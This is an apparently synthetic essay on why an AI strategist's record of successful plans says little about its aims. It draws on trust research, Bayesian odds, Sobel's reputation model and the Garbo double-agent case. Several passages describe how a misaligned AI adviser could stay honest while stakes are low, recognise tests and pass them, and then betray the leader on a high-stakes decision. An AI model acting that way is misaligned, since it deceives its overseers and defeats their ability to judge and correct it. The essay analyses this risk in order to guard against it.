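# Competence mistaken for benevolence in human trust of AI advisers

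## Ability, benevolence and integrity as grounds for trusting an AI strategist

People can mistake competence for benevolence in any adviser. After getting good advice many times, a person concludes that the adviser is skilled and also means well. The conclusion about skill may be sound while the one about motives has little evidence to support it. This error has become a practical concern with AI strategists, systems that propose or rank military or political courses of action for a leader who then decides. Psychologists have long studied trust between people at work, and engineers have studied trust in automated machinery. Their research offers a good deal to draw on, although most of it concerns bosses, colleagues and autopilots.

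A leader has an AI strategist whose plans have worked in exercises and in some real operations. When the staff overruled it, they usually turned out to be wrong. Its next plan is bigger, and the leader must decide how much authority to give it. The leader could have officers rework the plan line by line, approve it after a short read, or let the system start parts of it unprompted. The record of how the system's past advice turned out is good evidence of its skill at planning, but it is much less clear whether that record is also evidence of what the system is planning for.

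Parts of this situation already exist. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a trial called DASH 3 at its Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas. Seven teams, six of them from industry, brought battle-planning software, and American, Canadian and British operators worked with it. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that the best tools scored 97 percent for viability and tactical validity. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed. Viability means roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force.

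Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, qualify the comparison in two ways. First, the 97 percent tool came from a single vendor, which had people tidy the spreadsheets, standardize the data and convert the written background into a usable form before the software received the problem. Second, the trial was a two-week sprint, not a full deployment. The figures also compare the best machines with typical people. For the leader's question, though, what the score covers matters more. A plan can pass on fuel, timing and routing and still serve an end that the commander would reject, and none of the published measures test for that.

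Henley quotes one of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic. Nguyen said that some of the outputs were about 80 percent solutions, and that this increased her trust in the system. Her trust was modest and sensible, since she had come to see the software as a good starting point for planning. A leader who can look back on hundreds of such plans and faces rising stakes is in a harder position.

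The Pentagon has since begun to build software of this sort for commands around the world. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it unveiled a project called Agent Network on June 25, 2026. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But commanders choose from options the software has put together, so their decisions depend in good part on what the software favours when assembling them.

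### A model of trust with three factors

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Most later work uses this definition, in which being vulnerable means having something to lose.

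This leaves out several things that look like trust. A worker may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. A commander who acts on an AI strategist's plan because three officers have checked it is relying on the plan without necessarily trusting the system.

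Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform well in a particular domain. It doesn't necessarily carry over to other domains, so an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants good for the person trusting it, apart from any gain of its own. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to and without outside reward. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in this sense if the person trusting rejects that principle. Mayer and colleagues note a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where listeners judge a speaker on intelligence, character and goodwill.

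Reliance on an adviser also depends on the person's propensity to trust and the risk they perceive. Propensity to trust is a stable readiness to trust others in general, and it varies between people. It matters most before the person has any information about a particular party, and it can strengthen the effect of that information once it arrives. Perceived risk is the gains and losses a person sees in the situation, apart from the relationship. The person takes the risk if trust exceeds perceived risk, and otherwise does not. A leader may therefore need only modest trust in an AI strategist to hand it the supply schedule, but refuse it any say over a nuclear alert even while trusting it a great deal.

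The model therefore separates three things that people conflate in everyday talk: trustworthiness, trust and the act of handing over authority. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the adviser that would justify trust, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Trust is the leader's attitude, which can rest only on how the leader perceives those qualities. Handing over authority exposes the leader to loss in a way that a trusting attitude alone does not.

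Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, using the example of a mentor. A mentor with ability knows the profession, the company and its politics, and so could help a protégé, but might not. Even if the mentor is also known for integrity, the protégé may hesitate to admit mistakes, because the mentor may feel no particular attachment to them. A manager with little benevolence towards an employee might use such an admission for the company's good at the employee's expense. Benevolence alone is not enough either, since a kind mentor who does not know who in the company should hear what could do real damage to the protégé's career. A capable manager might also treat others badly but repeatedly favour one employee. That employee has evidence of goodwill, but also reason to wonder when they will be treated badly too. Whether they trust the manager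 depends partly on their propensity to trust.

Of these figures, the skilled and upright mentor with no attachment to the protégé is perhaps the closest to an AI strategist with a good record. A leader who works with such a system reveals a lot to it, including which losses are tolerable and where the political weak points are. The system's skill in planning does not by itself determine how it will use that information.

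People also learn about these factors at different times. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties and from observation. They propose that benevolence matters more as the relationship goes on, because people need direct dealings to learn whether someone is benevolent towards them. Sometimes people get the evidence only after taking a risk, as when an employee has to be vulnerable to a manager to see how the manager handles it. The 1995 paper did not test these propositions. If they hold, a leader who has used a system for two years may feel able to judge its benevolence simply because so much time has passed, even if nothing in that time tested it.

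In the model, outcomes also affect perceptions. When a risk turns out well, the person who took it thinks better of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on which they credit for the result. A manager whose employee does a critical task very well may credit skill, loyalty or both. Mayer and colleagues describe this behaviour without endorsing it. Still, the standard account of how trust ordinarily grows includes people inferring good motives from good results.

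### How much each factor counts

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, pooled 132 independent samples, partly to test whether ability, benevolence and integrity each have a separate effect on trust. They call ability the "can-do" part of trustworthiness because it concerns whether someone has the skills. Benevolence and integrity are the "will-do" part because they concern whether that person will choose to use those skills in the other person's interest. They calculated how strongly each factor correlates with trust, correcting for unreliable measurement, and then estimated each one's effect with the others held constant.

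| Factor | Correlation with trust | Separate effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 |
| Benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 |
| Propensity to trust | .27 | .12 |

All four separate effects were statistically significant. Ability, benevolence and integrity appear about equally important when each is considered separately. When they are considered together as explanations of the same trust, ability has a much larger effect than the other two, and integrity's effect falls to about a quarter of its original size.

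The shrinkage comes from overlap among the three ratings. Ability correlates .62 with benevolence and .66 with integrity, and benevolence and integrity correlate .68 with each other. A correlation of .62 means that two sets of ratings share about 38 percent of their variance, so people who rate a boss as capable tend to rate that boss as caring too, with plenty of exceptions. Capable colleagues may really be more decent on average, or raters may let one impression influence their other judgments, which psychologists call the halo effect. Correlations between ratings cannot show which explanation is right. The first would need separate evidence for machines, because whatever links skill to decency in people's careers may not apply to software.

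Colquitt and colleagues also found that some of the factors affect behaviour directly, not only through trust. In predicting risk-taking, trust had the largest effect (.25), but perceived integrity (.15) and perceived ability (.12) had effects of their own, while the analysis showed no such effect for benevolence. People apparently take more risks on someone they think able than their reported trust alone would predict. The samples came from workplaces, where people were judging leaders and co-workers, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for software. The ordering is still suggestive, since an AI strategist's record supplies more evidence about its ability than about the other two factors.

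### What benevolence and integrity can mean for a machine

Benevolence and integrity are matters of character in a person, but for an AI strategist they have to mean something a leader could, at least in principle, investigate. There are several candidates for that meaning.

A leader judging whether an AI strategist is benevolent could look at its aims, meaning the criteria by which it ranks plans. It might rank them by how fast they end a campaign, how few of the commander's own troops are lost, or how likely the commander is to accept them, and in many situations all three criteria would put the same plan on top. The leader could also look at the rules the system follows, such as reporting its uncertainty honestly or staying within the law of war, though this comes close to integrity. Or the leader could ask whether the company or ministry that made the system wanted good for the person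 using it. AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the match between a system's aims and those its users or makers intend. Users and makers may want different things, so a system can match its maker's wishes exactly while working against its user.

Mayer, who helped develop the 1995 model, has since applied it to AI with Singh. *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* treats benevolence as a property of the technology and the organization behind it together. In one example, a bank's AI favours married people in mortgage decisions. A married couple who think this unfair may judge the system high in benevolence towards them but low in integrity. Singh and Mayer also note that the factors interact. More ability normally makes an AI more trustworthy, but if a system exists to catch people who break a rule, more ability makes it less trustworthy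 to those it may catch. Similarly, if an AI strategist's aims conflict with the leader's, a long record of success is a reason for more caution, because the system will be good at achieving its own aims.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sorts the information behind people's trust in a machine into performance, process and purpose, which it matches with ability, integrity and benevolence respectively. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Purpose matches benevolence only loosely, because an officer can use a planning tool exactly as its designers intended and get no benefit from it if they built it to serve someone else's interests.

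Lee and See add to the organizational model an account of how people infer one sort of information from another. People who watch a system perform can infer something about its underlying process, and people who study the process can infer what the designers intended. Inferring purpose from results therefore requires some understanding of how the machine works. Many current AI systems are largely opaque, so a leader who uses one sees the results but lacks that understanding. This also affects how well trust holds up, because Lee and See report that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of motives than when it rests on reliable performance alone.

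Lee and See had in mind accidents in which people trusted a machine's ability too much. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, for example, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See therefore define trust calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. On a narrow reading of that definition, an AI strategist that plans brilliantly for the wrong ends deserves full trust.

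In their review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) hold that trust in AI concerns both performance and morality. Performance trust is confidence that a system works reliably and accurately, while moral trust is a judgement that it is ethical and sincere. A system can be highly capable but deceptive, or ethically aligned but unreliable. The researchers see no guarantee that a more intelligent AI will be more moral.

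Whether performance or morality matters more for trust depends on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for the AI in Google Maps, and morality for autonomous killer drones. An AI strategist is probably closer to the drones in its possible consequences, although to an officer, using it may feel more like asking Google Maps for a route.

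Measures of trust often blur the distinction. Everett and colleagues cite a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation that combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale. If the total rises after people watch a system succeed, researchers can't tell from the total alone whether people now think the system is more reliable, more principled or both.

### The objection that machines have no intentions

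Some philosophers think it is confused to call machines benevolent. In their view, real trust requires a party that can be moved by good will or respond to commitments. AI has no such motives, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. *Keep Trusting*, a paper on this debate, cites Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". The 1995 model lends the objection some support. Its definition of trust covers a party perceived as acting with volition, and for Mayer and colleagues, a farmer who plants in the hope of rain is taking a risk on the weather without trusting it. Lee and See also grant that automation lacks intentionality, which they see as a particular challenge for extending the idea of purpose from people to machines.

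The objection is strong against one part of benevolence. The mentor is attached to this particular protégé, which is a reason to expect the help to continue when circumstances change. It would be rash to infer a similar attachment from an AI strategist's plans.

Defenders of trust in AI have answered in different ways. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, appeals to technically mediated intentions manifest in the systems. This is close to Lee and See's remark that automation embodies the intentions of its designers. Chen (2021) addresses the "no-intentionality skeptic" with an account of intentionality. Everett and colleagues separate the philosophical question from the psychological one. Even if a machine cannot take part in a relationship of trust, people treat it as though it could. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust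 the moon".

To make a decision, the leader only needs to know which aims the system's choices serve when those aims conflict, and choices can favor some aims over others without a mind behind them. For example, Singh and Mayer apply the intentional stance, the practice of describing an artifact as if it had beliefs and goals, to an old-fashioned thermostat that turns on the furnace when the room is colder than the set point. If the house is uncomfortable, the sensor may be misreading the temperature, or the set point may not be the one the occupant wants. If the set point is wrong, repairing the sensor will only make the thermostat hold the wrong temperature more accurately.

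Singh and Mayer warn that this way of talking can hide the people and organizations behind the machine. An AI strategist may have many behind it, including the developer, the vendor that prepared the data and the ministry that wrote the requirements. Training can also leave it with aims that none of them chose. On this reading, an AI strategist is benevolent if its choices serve the good of the leader it advises, even when its maker's interests or a by-product of its training would favour a different plan. It has integrity if it keeps to principles the leader accepts, such as disclosing the weaknesses of the plan it ranks first.

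## What a record of success shows about an adviser's intentions

A leader who has seen an AI strategist's plans work ten times has good reason to think better of its skill. Whether there is any reason to think better of its aims depends on how often an adviser with different aims would have succeeded too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence comes in, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A leader who thinks it 90 percent likely that the adviser shares the state's aims puts the odds at 9 to 1. The rule is:

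*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

An adviser's success is evidence of good intentions only if a badly intentioned adviser would have been less likely to achieve it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the success if the adviser shares the state's aims, divided by its probability if the adviser has other aims. If both kinds of adviser would have succeeded equally often, the ratio is 1, and even an impressive success doesn't change the odds that the adviser shares the state's aims.

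### Ten victories against one conflict of interest

Suppose an adviser that shares the state's aims succeeds 95 percent of the time, and an adviser with other aims does equally well. For example, a system that ranks plans by how readily commanders accept them will favour plans that win, because commanders like those. The likelihood ratio for each success is 0.95 divided by 0.95, which is 1, so after ten successes the leader should still be at 90 percent.

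Now suppose the adviser with other aims is slightly worse at the job and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06. If the ten cases are independent, the ratios multiply to about 1.72, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 15.5 to 1. The leader's confidence in the adviser's intentions rises from 90 percent to about 94 percent.

The same ten successes raise the leader's confidence in the adviser's ability far more than confidence in its aims. Suppose a highly able adviser succeeds 95 percent of the time and a mediocre one 60 percent, and the leader starts out thinking the two equally likely. Ten successes multiply the odds that the adviser is highly able by about 99, so the leader ends at about 99 percent. The different starting points explain little of the contrast. If the leader had also started at 50 percent on whether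 the adviser's aims were good, ten successes would have raised that figure only to 63 percent, given success rates of 95 percent for a well-meaning adviser and 90 percent for an ill-meaning one.

A single case in which the adviser's interests conflict with the state's can reveal more about its aims than all ten victories. The best plan might shrink the system's role by handing a task back to human staff, or leave out a product that the system's maker sells. If an adviser that shares the state's aims would give faithful advice in such a case 95 percent of the time, and an adviser with other aims 30 percent, the ratio is about 3.2. One piece of faithful advice would then raise the leader's confidence that the adviser shares the state's aims from 90 percent to about 97. It would take 22 ordinary successes to raise it as much, if the two kinds of adviser succeed 95 and 90 percent of the time.

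| What the leader sees | Hypothesis and rival | Chance under each | Total likelihood ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten successes | Shares the state's aims, or has others | 95% and 95% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Ten successes | Shares the state's aims, or has others | 95% and 90% | 1.72 | 90% | 94% |
| Ten successes | Highly able, or mediocre | 95% and 60% | 99 | 50% | 99% |
| One piece of faithful advice where interests conflict | Shares the state's aims, or has others | 95% and 30% | 3.17 | 90% | 97% |

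The gain from the conflict case disappears if the adviser recognises the case as a test. An adviser with other aims would then have good reason to give faithful advice, so its rate of doing so would rise from 30 percent towards 95 and the ratio would fall towards 1. If it spotted half of the tests, one piece of faithful advice would raise the leader's confidence only to about 93 percent, slightly less than the ten victories did with success rates of 95 and 90 percent.

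All these percentages are invented, and the success rate of a badly intentioned adviser is much harder to estimate than the others. Leaders have seen plenty of mediocre planners and know roughly how often they fail, but nobody has seen a similar number of advisers known to have bad intentions. Their success rate could even be higher than 95 percent, since an adviser that ignores civilian losses or hides a plan's legal problems has more plans to choose from. If such an adviser succeeded 98 percent of the time, ten successes should lower the leader's confidence in its aims from 90 percent to about 87 percent.

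Failures are also evidence. If the two kinds of adviser succeed 95 and 90 percent of the time, they fail 5 and 10 percent of the time, so each failure halves the odds. A leader who had reached 94 percent after ten successes would drop to about 89 after one failure, just below the starting point. Ten successes may also provide less evidence than ten independent observations would. Exercises that share the same terrain, opponent and scoring rules are closer to one observation repeated, which weakens the conclusion about ability too.

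The record also can't justify the 90 percent that the leader started with, which has to rest on other things, such as who built the system and how they trained it. After a long run of victories, the leader may come to think they justify that figure, even though they have hardly changed it.

### Sobel's model of credibility

The arithmetic above assumes that each kind of adviser behaves well at a fixed rate, but an adviser that plans ahead can choose when to behave well. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how one party decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can communicate reliability only through actions.

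Two players, an adviser and a receiver, meet repeatedly. Each time, the adviser knows a fact that the receiver needs in order to act. The fact has two possible values, such as whether the enemy will attack in the north or the south. The adviser reports one of them, truly or falsely, and the receiver decides how far to commit to the report, hedging if they wish by choosing an action between the two extremes. Afterwards the receiver learns the truth and revises their opinion of the adviser.

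The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver can only assign a probability to each. The stakes also vary, so a mistake may do much more harm on one occasion than on another.

An enemy in this position must weigh the harm a lie would do now against the influence it would lose later, because a receiver who discovers the lie will never trust the enemy's advice again. True advice helps the receiver today but preserves the enemy's credibility. When the stakes are low, the enemy tells the truth because a lie would gain it too little. When the stakes are high enough to outweigh everything it could still gain later, it lies. Sobel writes in his abstract that an agent can sometimes benefit from choosing to "cash in on his reputation".

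A receiver who understands this will grow more cautious as the stakes rise, which makes lying less rewarding. In the game's solution, the enemy therefore sometimes chooses at random whether to lie, instead of following a schedule the receiver could predict. But the receiver cannot remove the danger by counting true reports. An enemy would also send true reports when the stakes are low, so the likelihood ratio of each such report is close to 1.

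*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives the example of a board that chooses someone for a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, in each of five terms. One candidate is dependable and worth 0.5 to the board each term. The other is more effective, and is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board likes and 0 if they follow the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the effective candidate really prefers its policy. If there were only one term, the board should hire the dependable candidate.

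With five terms to fill, the board hires the effective candidate for the first four, even though the odds are two to one that they dislike its policy. During the first three terms, the candidate follows the board's policy whatever their real preference. In the fourth, a candidate who dislikes the policy follows it half the time, and in the fifth they would follow their own preference if hired. If the board sees the opposite policy in the fourth term, it hires the dependable candidate for the fifth. Otherwise it picks between the two at random. A candidate who dislikes the board's policy earns 2 units a term for following it and 3 for following their own, but pretending to agree keeps them in the job for at least four terms. They collect 10 units over the five terms on average, against 7 if they had shown their preference at once.

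The board updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule throughout. After three terms of perfect conduct, it still puts the chance that the candidate shares its preference at one in three, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved perfectly. The fourth term is the first in which the two kinds could behave differently, so good conduct in that term raises the figure to one half.

The board still benefits from the arrangement. It can expect about 4.2 units over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the dependable candidate. Sobel likewise presents the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. A state might get years of excellent advice from an AI strategist with the wrong aims, as long as it never gives the system a decision worth betraying the state for. The risk is that the leader will treat those years as a reason to hand over such a decision.

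Trust can also make betrayal more tempting. In *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secretly gained the ability to read an opponent's messages. They begin with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read a rival's serve but saved this knowledge for the points that could decide the match. In their model, a spy who can read the messages also waits. Each round in which the spy doesn't act on them makes the target somewhat less suspicious, so the target writes more honestly and its messages become more valuable to exploit. Such a quiet round is evidence that no one is listening, but only to the extent that a listening spy might have acted in that round.

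A leader can do the arithmetic correctly and still misjudge an adviser. Suppose the leader starts out 90 percent sure that the adviser is a friend, and assumes that an enemy would lie at a steady rate of one report in ten. Ten true reports then seem to raise the chance of a friend to 96 percent. But if an enemy would also have told the truth in all ten cases because the stakes were low, the chance is still 90 percent. When the large decision comes, the leader will put the risk of facing an enemy at about 4 percent when it is really 10.

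### Garbo's true reports

The British Security Service, MI5, used this strategy against Germany in the Second World War. MI5's *Agent GARBO* recounts the career of Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism and offered to spy for Britain in 1941. After British officials turned him away, he got German intelligence to recruit him. The Germans believed he was in England, but he was in Lisbon, writing reports with the help of a guidebook and magazines from the library. In 1942 the British brought him to London, where MI5 gave him the codename Garbo and a case officer, Tomás Harris. The two men eventually invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each.

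MI5's priority from the beginning was to build German confidence in its agents until the Allies could use them for military deception. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of Garbo's imaginary agents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true and bore a postmark dated well before the landings, but MI5 had timed the letter to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports were "magnificent".

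The Allies did much the same in June 1944. Garbo told his controllers to listen at 3 a.m. on June 6, when he would send word that troops were leaving for France. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO, MI5's most extraordinary double agent* explains that the British sent this warning to maintain his credibility and timed it to make no military difference. The German operator was not on the air then, but the Germans realised the next day what they had missed and thought Garbo more reliable than before.

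Three days after the landings, Garbo sent the false message that all this had prepared for. He reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would soon come in the Pas de Calais, from General Patton's army group, which did not exist. According to MI5, the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August to meet the expected attack. Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from there to Normandy.

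Garbo's record was only one cause of this result. Hitler had thought all along that the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place, and MI5's other agents supported the story. But the Germans trusted Garbo because of his true reports, and they misjudged what those reports showed. They could see that the reports were accurate. To learn anything about his loyalty, they needed to ask whether an agent under British control would have sent them too. A warning that arrives too late does the British almost no harm, so a British agent could send it as readily as a German one. A report that had led to the loss of an Allied convoy would have been much better evidence of loyalty to Germany.

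Most of an AI strategist's record consists of work that a system with the wrong aims could do without sacrificing those aims, such as producing an excellent plan in an exercise like the Nellis trial.

Garbo's story departs from Sobel's model in one respect, because in the model his lie would have ended his credibility once the Germans learned the truth. Instead, on July 29, seven weeks after the false message, they told him he had won the Iron Cross. An attack that never comes looks much like one the enemy has postponed or called off, so the message never became plainly false to the Germans.

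Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as financial gurus. Even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong, so a false report does not expose a dishonest one. They find that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. War is at least as noisy as the stock market, so when a plan fails, the leader may not be able to tell bad luck from bad advice. A system with a 95 percent success rate may therefore be able to cause some failures that serve its own ends without being exposed.

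### What carries over to an AI adviser

*The Confidence Game* (2026) applies the economics of reputation to users who delegate tasks to AI agents without being sure what type of agent they are dealing with. Several of Sobel's assumptions suit an AI strategist well. The leader cannot observe its aims directly and has to judge them mainly by its conduct. The stakes vary from routine supply schedules to decisions about war, and a system with access to the plans and the intelligence can usually tell how high they are. Good advice on small matters also brings authority over larger ones, as it did for Garbo.

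Sobel's enemy weighs what a lie would gain now against the influence it would lose later. It is less certain that an AI strategist would care about its future authority. A system that handles each request separately and has no goals beyond it has no reason to build a reputation. But AI safety researchers have an argument that many systems would care about their future authority. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the principle of instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. For an AI strategist, keeping the leader's confidence would be one of these intermediate goals. The argument applies only to systems that pursue long-term goals, and whether a system does so has to be checked case by case.

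A leader can also run into trouble with an honest adviser. A system that aims to end campaigns quickly may choose the plans the state would want in every small operation, report honestly each time, and then in a large war favour an ending that the state would find appalling. Its early successes still had a likelihood ratio of 1, because a system that shared the state's aims would have chosen the same plans in those small operations.

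Sobel's enemy wants the opposite of what the receiver wants, whereas an AI strategist with imperfect aims would probably agree with the leader about most things and differ over a few. This makes disaster less likely on any given day, but it also makes the difference in aims harder to find, because few cases in the record will have involved it.

Sobel's model also includes a friendly adviser who simply tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows why even a friendly adviser might lie. In his model, the adviser has the same preferences as the decision-maker, who suspects it of favouring one course of action. If the adviser worries enough about appearing biased, it has a reason to lie, and in the extreme case its advice conveys no information. If officers suspect an AI strategist of favouring escalation, for example, a well-intentioned system trying to keep their trust might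 recommend restraint even when it has good evidence that restraint will fail. When interests conflict, advice that looks faithful may therefore come from concern for reputation, whether the adviser is good or bad.

The assumption that the adviser stays the same throughout fits software worst. Pujol was the same man in 1944 as in 1942, but a vendor can retrain or replace the model behind an AI strategist between two exercises without changing its name or interface. The leader's record of 200 plans may then cover several systems, and the current one may have produced only the last 20. In other ways software is easier to examine than a spy, because its users can run the same version many times on cases that differ only in what is at stake.

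### Whether more capable models behave better

The best reply is that ability and good conduct go together in the AI systems people use. If so, an adviser's successes are indirect evidence of good aims, because they show ability. Developers sometimes present the two together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces that model as both the most intelligent and the best-aligned in the world.

The reply is sound as a matter of probability. Suppose 95 percent of highly able systems share their users' aims and 85 percent of mediocre ones do. A leader who thinks a system is equally likely to be highly able or mediocre should start out 90 percent confident that it shares his aims. Ten victories make it about 99 percent likely that the system is highly able, which raises his confidence in its aims to just under 95 percent. Further victories can't raise it above 95 percent, because only 95 percent of highly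 able systems share their users' aims, and the victories don't show whether this system is among the other 5 percent.

There is evidence of a link. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 configurations of language models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Each model judged thousands of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. The groups differed in nine respects, including age, number, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much weight each model gave each factor, then measured how far these weights were from those people gave in the Moral Machine experiment, which gathered 40 million decisions from around the world.

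Larger models came closer to the human pattern. A tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21 percent, and size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also did better, especially among the smaller ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found a similar link with size among open models. It also found that updates did not consistently bring a model closer to human judgements, and that many models put too much weight on particular ethical principles.

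These studies measure moral competence (knowing what is right, or at least what most people would call right), which is separate from moral motivation (being moved to do it). A model can predict what the public thinks a car should do and still ignore that opinion when it plans an operation. An ill-intentioned adviser would find such knowledge useful for writing plans that the leader will find acceptable. Human judgment is also a doubtful standard in places. A model can match it more closely by copying the weight people give to social status or physical fitness, and a commander might not want either to affect who lives.

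Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but argue that this is largely because of safety training. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, train them to follow written principles, and pay testers to provoke bad behaviour so that they can correct it. On this account, a highly capable model would not show the same match if it had never had this training or if someone had removed its effects. The link between capability and moral agreement could weaken if competition led developers to spend less on safety, or if they released open models without the training.

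Takemoto's results can't settle whether this is right. Takemoto mostly chose models that developers had trained to follow instructions, because models without that training often give unreliable answers. The sample therefore has few of the large models without it that are needed to separate the effect of size from that of training. Large developers may also put more safety work into their biggest models. Takemoto found that including a model's release date did not improve the prediction, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, and a date is a poor measure of how much safety work went into a model.

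This dispute involves the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong put it forward in 2012 and 2013. Armstrong said that expecting morality to follow from intelligence is like asking how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The thesis concerns what is possible, so a positive correlation among existing models does not refute it. Its defenders draw on David Hume's point that facts about how the world is do not imply how it ought to be. They argue that intelligence helps an agent learn the facts and choose effective means, but that the goal has to come from elsewhere.

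Myers and Everett also describe the opposing tradition. Socrates argued that no one does wrong knowingly, and Kant based moral agency on rationality. Some moral realists, who think moral claims describe facts about the world, expect a more intelligent agent to discover more of those facts. Some philosophers add that anyone who truly understands a moral reason is moved by it. If both views are correct, a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good.

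Even a machine moved by moral truth would not be quite what the leader wants, because it would serve morality and might work against a state whose war it judged unjust. The argument also depends on a very general kind of intelligence, whereas a record of winning exercises shows skill in only one domain.

At least one kind of good conduct, admitting ignorance, does not seem to need great ability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, among the questions it could not answer correctly. In one set of results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable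 models took the top three places for accuracy, the highest with 67 percent of questions answered correctly, but none of these was among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

The difference between a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance matters a good deal to a commander, because the guess may go straight into a plan, while the admission sends the staff to look elsewhere. But a low rate of wrong guesses doesn't show that a model knows much, since it can keep the rate low by declining almost every question.

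A model that guesses does not necessarily have bad aims, since its training may have rewarded answers more than admissions of ignorance. But integrity in an adviser includes admitting ignorance, and here a very small model did this better than the most accurate ones. The results do not show why, though they are consistent with the view that good conduct depends heavily on what developers choose to train for. A leader who knows how a developer trained a system, and how it behaves when it does not know something, already knows most of what its successes could indirectly suggest about its aims.

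## How success changes ratings of unrelated traits

Leaders who see a plan succeed usually form an opinion of the adviser behind it without calculating likelihood ratios, and they draw on that opinion when someone asks how skilled, honest or loyal the adviser is. Psychologists have known for about a century that people's ratings of such separate traits tend to rise and fall together. Some of the first evidence came from military officers.

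Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, examined one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. The officer's ratings of intelligence correlated .51 with ratings of physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character, according to *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook on selecting and rating staff.

Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too similar. A cadet's build is weak evidence of his intelligence, so an officer who judged the two separately should have produced a correlation well below .51. Traits should also differ in how closely they are related to intelligence. Leadership surely depends on it more than physique does, yet the two correlations are only .07 apart. Eight officers also rated the cadets on flying, a very specialized skill, and on general ability as an officer, and these ratings correlated .67 on average. Thorndike concluded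 that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". They thought of a man as generally good or generally poor, and this influenced every rating they gave him, a pattern Thorndike called a halo.

His argument is strongest for physique. Nobody knows how closely intelligence and character are related, so part of the .64 may reflect a real relationship. The same doubt applies to the workplace ratings that Colquitt and colleagues pooled. To show that one judgement influences another, a researcher has to change the first while keeping the facts behind the second constant.

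### A warm lecturer and a cold one

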